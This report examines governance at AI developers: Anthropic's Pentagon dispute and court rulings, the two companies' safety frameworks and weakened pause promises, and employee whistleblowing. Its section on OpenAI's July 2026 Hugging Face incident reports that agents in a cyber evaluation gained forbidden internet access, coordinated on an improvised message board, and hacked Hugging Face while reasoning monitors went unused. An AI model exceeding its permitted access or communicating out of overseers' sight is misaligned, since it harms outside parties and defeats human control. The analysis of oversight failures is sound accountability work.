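A long slowdown would be harder to afford. If Anthropic paid the $800 billion evenly over eight years, it would owe $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue amounts to about $67 billion a year, so sales would have to grow by half to cover computing, before it paid any staff. That is a modest target for a company whose revenue grew 45% in three months, but it would be hard to reach if Anthropic stopped releasing better models for two or three years while its competitors continued. Its cash would cover the gap for some time, but investors might not want to put more money into a company that had stopped growing.

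The eight-year schedule is an assumption, and the real payments will be uneven. Anthropic can also decide how to use the computing under these commitments. It could devote more to safety research or to serving existing models to more customers. The company needs revenue, and a new model is the most obvious way to get it, but not the only one.

In its filing, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but that any slowdown in development would have to be industry-wide. It also wrote that its business would lose to competitors if it failed to use AI to improve AI. The company has long argued that a careful developer helps more by staying at the frontier, so it might have taken this position without owing anyone money. Its financial commitments make the position harder to change, but there is no public case so far of a payment schedule settling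 a decision about a particular model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon is a customer, but it can also use state power against a supplier that refuses its terms. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its terms for this work to permit uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

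That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two on autonomous killing and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

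The Pentagon had serious objections. An official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that the two categories had large gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk Claude refusing unexpectedly. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) defended the government's position on democratic grounds, arguing that elected leaders and their appointees, not companies, should set the terms of war.

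These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do much more. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

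Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed within a week.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the military and owned large stakes in Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

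By then, state power had led Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations with a valuable customer. The threats did not make it give up the other two.

### The courts' split rulings

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, section 3252 of title 10 concerns defense contracts, while the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, can apply to contracts across the government.

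In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond section 3252, a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic could not view, change or shut down models it had delivered. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

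The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in its review of the designation under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the military considered authorized. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic might build into a model before delivery, so the company's inability to interfere afterward did not remove his concern. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

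The judges disagreed most about how much evidence is needed to support a fear of future sabotage. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that nobody had explained why such tests would miss hidden changes. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to the unpredictability of AI models and to the government's judgment about whom to trust. The majority's approach is more worrying for any developer that wants to restrict military uses, because openly refusing a use can become evidence that the developer might sabotage that use. Anthropic's request for a rehearing similarly objected that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

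That request, filed on October 13, was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling too.

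For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defense work. Other agencies can still use Claude, and so can contractors in their non-defense work. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its defense contracts because, as Lin stressed, the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

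The government has also needed Anthropic. While its lawyers defended the designation in May, officials were looking for ways to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A developer with a weaker model, less cash or fewer other customers might have accepted Hegseth's terms.

### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

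OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, but said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies, on running its models only in the cloud, and on a safety layer that its own staff would control, rather than on Anthropic's prohibitions. OpenAI argued that this protected the public better than a written ban. It also opposed the designation of Anthropic.

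Each approach has a weakness. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its prohibitions and could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI's safety layer might stop a forbidden use, but a contract based on current law offers less protection if the law permits surveillance that the public would find unacceptable. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company. After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement.

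It is hard to say whether state power changed OpenAI's decision to sign the Pentagon contract. There is no evidence that the government threatened the company, which had removed its general ban on military uses two years earlier. But OpenAI signed knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. The public reaction seems to have changed the contract's wording more than anything the Pentagon did.

The Pentagon had bargaining power partly because it had several suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other developers had never raised its concerns, and by June the military was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A developer can restrict its own models, but it cannot stop the government from buying a similar model from a competitor with fewer restrictions.

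## How executives and safety teams make decisions under the mission

Employees test a model, a small group of managers weighs the results, and one or two executives approve the launch. Boards, investors and governments seldom decide whether a model is ready. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out this process, so outsiders can see what should happen to a model with an unexplained test result.

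### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of company leaders from several departments. The SAG either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or recommends a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The SAG then recommends launching the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

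The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. They can reject the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the SAG, which expressly has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. They also appoint the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The SAG can therefore inform the chief executive's decisions but is poorly placed to resist them.

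The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release because OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its results and its reasons for going ahead, redacted where it thinks necessary.

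Worrying results outside the three categories get less attention. For example, signs that a model undermines its own safeguards fall under a "research category" and affect a release mainly if the model has already reached High in one of the three.

The chief executive also has the final say on changes to the framework, after the SAG makes a recommendation. A chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore change it unless the board objects.

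### A release decision at Anthropic

Under the second version of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff sent a similar report to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan took in 2024. Amodei and Kaplan, both co-founders, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust, a stricter requirement than OpenAI's.

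The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on disclosure. The edition that took effect in July has rules for regular Risk Reports, including what they contain, what the company may redact, and how outside reviewers examine them.

In April 2026 the trust also gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings, according to Anthropic's log of changes. The trustees can now get a technical opinion that the founders' staff did not write, which partly solves their information problem, but they still can't order a delay.

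### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a European code of practice and a California law often called SB 53. The California law lets a large developer write its own safety rules but requires it to follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

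Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The comparison is more mixed than that.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | California can penalize departures |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
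| Risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Models | Those for release, some internal ones, and some still in development | Mainly those released, and internal ones in some cases |
| At the highest threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit duty to halt development |
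| Outside testers | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" use them |

The group is right about the duty to halt and internal models, which are serious omissions. The difference on outside testers is small, because the older promise also leaves the choice to OpenAI. However, the newer framework covers more risks and sets a lower bar for severe harm. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and legal requirements brought back a related risk a year later, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. The law still leaves OpenAI's strictest promises voluntary.

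The newer framework is also harder to change quietly. The legal department oversees revisions. OpenAI presents important ones to the SSC and must publish them within 30 days, along with its reasons for making them.

A dispute has already begun over whether OpenAI follows the framework, which has three risk tiers for most of its categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI assigned no tiers to GPT-6 Astra or two earlier releases. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied.

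The complaint is weakest on cybersecurity, because readers can work out the missing tier. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the older Preparedness Framework, which describes that rating in almost the same words as the top cyber tier. But the older framework has no rating for loss of control, so readers can't infer that tier from a published score. OpenAI could reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A court might accept that for one category, but it is a strange explanation for omitting every tier in three releases.

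### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, grouped safeguards into levels that became stricter as models became more dangerous. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

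Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It then applied that standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

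In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Time reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

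The new promise applies in few situations. If three companies are within weeks of one another, none is clearly ahead, and a rule like this would let all three continue. Even a clear leader could avoid a delay by judging the risk modest. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a competition clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

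Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a lesson from more than two years of using the policy and a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Revising a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, and outsiders learn more from the Risk Reports than from a pledge. However, the main argument against pausing alone already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to stop is useful mainly because it still applies when the company has strong reasons to continue. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, other developers and governments have little reason to rely on it.

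### The computing pledge and the closed teams

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

This was less than a fifth of OpenAI's future computing. If the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the team would get 20, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. Once the company was using 500 units a year, the team's share would be 1%.

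OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both of its leaders left. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

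The wording of OpenAI's promise gives it a partial defense. On an even schedule, the team would have been due only about a fifth of the promised computing by May 2024, so a low total after ten months does not prove a breach. But OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, and it has not published what the team received. It also closed the only team to which it had promised the computing. It could have kept the promise by giving the remainder to other safety researchers, but no public accounting shows whether it did.

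OpenAI later closed two more teams. The team that advised on whether the company and society were ready for artificial general intelligence closed in October 2024. The Mission Alignment team, a handful of people who promoted the mission inside and outside the company, closed in February 2026. OpenAI described the second closure as a routine reorganization and moved the staff to other work. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products.

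A company can close a safety team without reducing its safety work. Researchers reassigned to work with the people training a model may learn of problems earlier and have more chance to fix them, but they lose a separate budget and a manager whose main job is to argue for safety. To tell whether a reorganization was harmful, outsiders would need to know how many people and how much computing power the safety work had before and after.

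### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of safety decisions made below board level. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's review of the published evidence.

- **Late May:** An internal team noticed that an AI agent was using an improvised message board, and that agents had gained forbidden internet access.
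- **June 27:** Staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **July 4–5:** The agents overloaded an internal server. The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and began repairs, which also erased the message board.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **July 10–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
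- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **July 19–21:** A security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. It connected its agents to the attack the next day and made this public on July 21.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Some employees had seen the warning signs about six weeks before July 5, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on that date did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They therefore treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests restart.

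Those leaders resemble the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that they worked at the same company as the people who knew. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the June 27 advice, because the responders had already connected the activity to the evaluation. They may have thought the agents were still safely contained. The public record doesn't show what the responders knew about the May events, or whether anyone considered the downsides of stopping. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

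The formal release process had little effect on these choices. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Preparedness Framework covers some internal models, but its procedure leads up to a launch and doesn't specify who must approve restarting a test.

OpenAI had already warned in its framework that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework therefore requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before a model with High cyber capability goes into large-scale internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, had that rating. The danger is the same in a test, although OpenAI could argue that a test is not internal "deployment".

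OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly training runs and internal coding agents. The expanded system uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The computing required might have been a reason to leave the tests out, but no public document shows that anyone left them out for that reason.

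The SSC's role before July 19 is unknown, including whether it had any say in restarting the tests. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls. A week later, it promised to review the completed findings with the committee and the SAG.

### New controls and outside investigations

OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. It also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

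Another change is that, for the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders saw no clear need to stop, so they let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, staff would have to justify continuing. This is a good way for people to use authority when they lack information, provided that managers don't punish them for false alarms.

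OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. OpenAI limited their 91-page report to the period of July 7–13, according to Fortune. That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May, the advice of June 27 or the response on July 5. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the management decisions before July 7.

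State officials may learn more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. California sued in November.

Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to an outside vendor's configuration errors. It considers OpenAI's incident more serious, partly because staff discovered the problem early but did not deal with it properly.

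### Paused work and limited releases

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security rules and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not meet them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run.

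This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra. The company gave up research time and moved staff to safety work, although outsiders cannot estimate the cost of the delay.

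The pause was narrower than a literal reading of the Preparedness Framework would require. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it let some work on Astra continue while it developed the new requirements, and announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework.

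OpenAI can answer that its rating was still provisional on August 7 and that it specified security controls the same day. This defense is reasonable, but it makes the promise to halt much weaker, since the company can decide which controls are adequate and carry on almost at once. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised safeguards it should have defined in advance.

The restrictions did not last long. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, two days after saying it was still on hold, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after announcing that the model might be Critical. The new controls may have been ready by then. Outsiders would need the test results and OpenAI's reasons for restarting to know whether it ended the pause because of the evidence or the schedule.

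Anthropic has also accepted limits on sales. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release and gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems first. A limited release reduces revenue, but a company gives up less than it would by stopping training, because it can keep developing the model and working with valuable customers.

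### Promises to slow down

Altman has promised more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires. In *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman told the council in September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. He said that no level of catastrophic risk, even 0.1%, was acceptable, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. The framework still allows the chief executive to accept "any residual risks". Altman did not say what finding would make OpenAI slow down next time, or for how long.

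Anthropic was much more guarded in its share filing a month later, where it set the condition that any slowdown be industry-wide. Mowshowitz thinks the filing also understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Each company told its audience something that audience probably wanted to hear. Diplomats worried about AI want restraint, and investors want to know that their company will not stop while its rivals continue. Neither statement is strong evidence of what the company would do. If Anthropic had said in a share filing that it would pause alone, the statement would have been more informative, because it could have lowered the share price.

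### Four explanations for a broken promise

Competition or poor information can lead a company to do less than it promised, though people often assume the cause is either a sincere change of mind or hypocrisy.

A sincere change of belief should leave evidence from before the promise became inconvenient, such as memos, research results or objections from staff who had no stake in a launch. It should also sometimes lead to stricter rules, and both companies' revisions did so to some extent. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 but gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then gave the trust more power over outside reviews. But the rules the companies relaxed were generally the ones that would have cost them more.

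Anthropic cites competition as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone. If that explanation is right, the company should become more cautious when its lead grows or when rivals accept the same limits. Anthropic could make this possible to check by stating how it measures its lead and what level of risk it considers significant. If it then had a lead and faced significant risk by those measures but did not delay, competition would no longer be an adequate excuse.

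If the main problem was poor information, we would expect leaders to have acted quickly once they learned the facts, and not to have avoided learning them. This fits OpenAI's response in July, when it began stopping the evaluation on the day of the July 19 alert and disclosed its involvement two days later. The advice of June 27 fits less well. The most useful evidence would be the messages around that decision, which could show who gave the advice, what they had been told about May, who else received the advice, and whether anyone mentioned a deadline.

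Bad faith means that executives never intended to keep a promise, or knowingly concealed that they were breaking it. Outcomes alone can't establish this, because all the other explanations can lead to the same outcome. For the computing pledge, records of OpenAI's internal allocations from 2023 would help tell the explanations apart. If managers reserved the 20% and later gave it to products, competition or a change in priorities is the more likely explanation. If nobody ever reserved it, the promise was careless at best. Messages showing that executives knew this when they announced the pledge would be evidence of bad faith, but no such evidence is public so far.

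The explanations can also combine. A company rushing to keep up with competitors may leave some tests unmonitored to save computing power, so its executives really do not know what the models are doing. To find out whether this happened, investigators would have to ask whether anyone had proposed monitoring those tests before July, and why the company had not done it.

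## What employees can do and what they can say

Employees often learn of a worrying test result before directors, investors or regulators do. Apart from the limited votes that Anthropic gives its staff, they have no formal control over what happens next, but they can object or leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, calls leaving an organization that is getting worse "exit" and trying to change it "voice". Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives them a reason to object first.

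Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so employees have more influence when they could resign. Resignations can weaken that influence, because the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers would object to a hasty launch. If 100 of them resign, and a fifth of their replacements would also object, the company is left with 120 objectors.

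Hirschman also explained why people stay in organizations they believe are doing harm. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe would still be exposed to it after resigning, unlike a driver who dislikes a car and can buy another brand. Hirschman's example was the officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them in advance, while the chance to object eased the officials' consciences.

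### Scarce skills and unvested shares

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies pay heavily for them. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta replied that only a few senior roles attracted offers of that size. These employees have leverage because the next model may be late if several of them leave. Safety researchers have less, since their departure may make the model less safe without delaying it.

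This leverage may not last, because employees cannot slow a company by withholding work that its models can do. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Stanford students that technically minded people had "a year to add something" before AI took over improving AI, though his timing may be wrong (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*).

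Unvested shares make leaving expensive. Suppose an employee receives 12,000 Anthropic shares that vest evenly over four years. An employee who leaves after one year keeps 3,000 shares and loses the other 9,000, worth $747,000 at the listing price of $83. If the share price doubles, the cost of leaving doubles too. Objecting has no direct cost, but a successful objection that delays an important product may reduce the value of everyone's shares, including those of the colleagues whose support the objector needs.

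A coming listing adds to the pressure. Employees with vested shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, and a public dispute could spoil the listing that would let them sell freely. Insiders typically have to wait up to six months after a listing before they can sell everything. Once they have sold, staff may become more independent because they have less to lose by objecting or leaving. Anthropic's employees are now approaching that point, while OpenAI's are still waiting for a listing.

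Outside California, some staff also face contractual limits on where they can work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British employees from working for rivals for up to a year while still giving them full pay.

### From the founding of Anthropic to the 2024 departures

Anthropic began with a group resignation from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues, including Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy. They founded Anthropic the following year. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied the common claims that the split was over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or its sale of products. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things cautiously and honestly, and that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. OpenAI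 said at the time of the departures that it supported the move and expected the new project to focus more on research than on products.

Some of OpenAI's most safety-minded leaders left and founded a competitor, Anthropic. Their departure may have raised standards, since OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also intensified the race, and Anthropic later gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

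Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced their departures on May 14, 2024. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. He left for a project he described as personally meaningful, a new AI company. Leike wrote three days later that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Altman acknowledged the complaint, but OpenAI closed the team. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

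### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon announced his resignation on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

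He objected mainly to the race between AI developers. AFP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually lead it to cut corners.

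Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as strongly.

Neither company replied immediately, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote, "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human aims. He is still at the company, and his post suggests at least some senior staff can be very frank in public without losing their jobs.

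David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay.

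OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That is compatible with Robinson's criticism, because a company that learns by trial and error also keeps improving. A better answer would name dangers that OpenAI does not handle this way. The Preparedness Framework is supposed to cover such dangers by requiring safeguards before release, so Robinson's argument implies that its requirements do too little in practice.

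### OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them for life from criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Under its equity documents, anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days could lose all their vested shares. This penalty was unusually harsh, since departing employees normally forfeit only the shares they have not yet earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the organized sales where they could sell their shares.

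The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox on May 17, the same week Sutskever and Leike left.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published April 2023 documents with Altman's signature that allowed the company to cancel shares. Executives sign many documents without reading them closely, so the signature does not show that he was lying, but it does make him responsible for the terms. Vox also found that the company had given some departing staff only a week to decide whether to sign.

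Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. In June it said that current and former employees would have equal access to share sales. The duty to keep confidential information secret remained.

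In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this conflicted with the company's mission and said the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's terms appear to have affected fewer people and did not threaten vested shares, but they also became public only after outsiders asked about them.

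### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a right to report dangers, and no contract can take that right away. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules on safety and transparency. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

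Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

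An OpenAI tester who realized in June 2026 that agents were reaching the internet could have used this law. The tester would probably have needed only to suspect that OpenAI had departed from its published framework. But the law would not have protected the tester for warning Hugging Face directly, because its list of permitted recipients does not include companies in danger.

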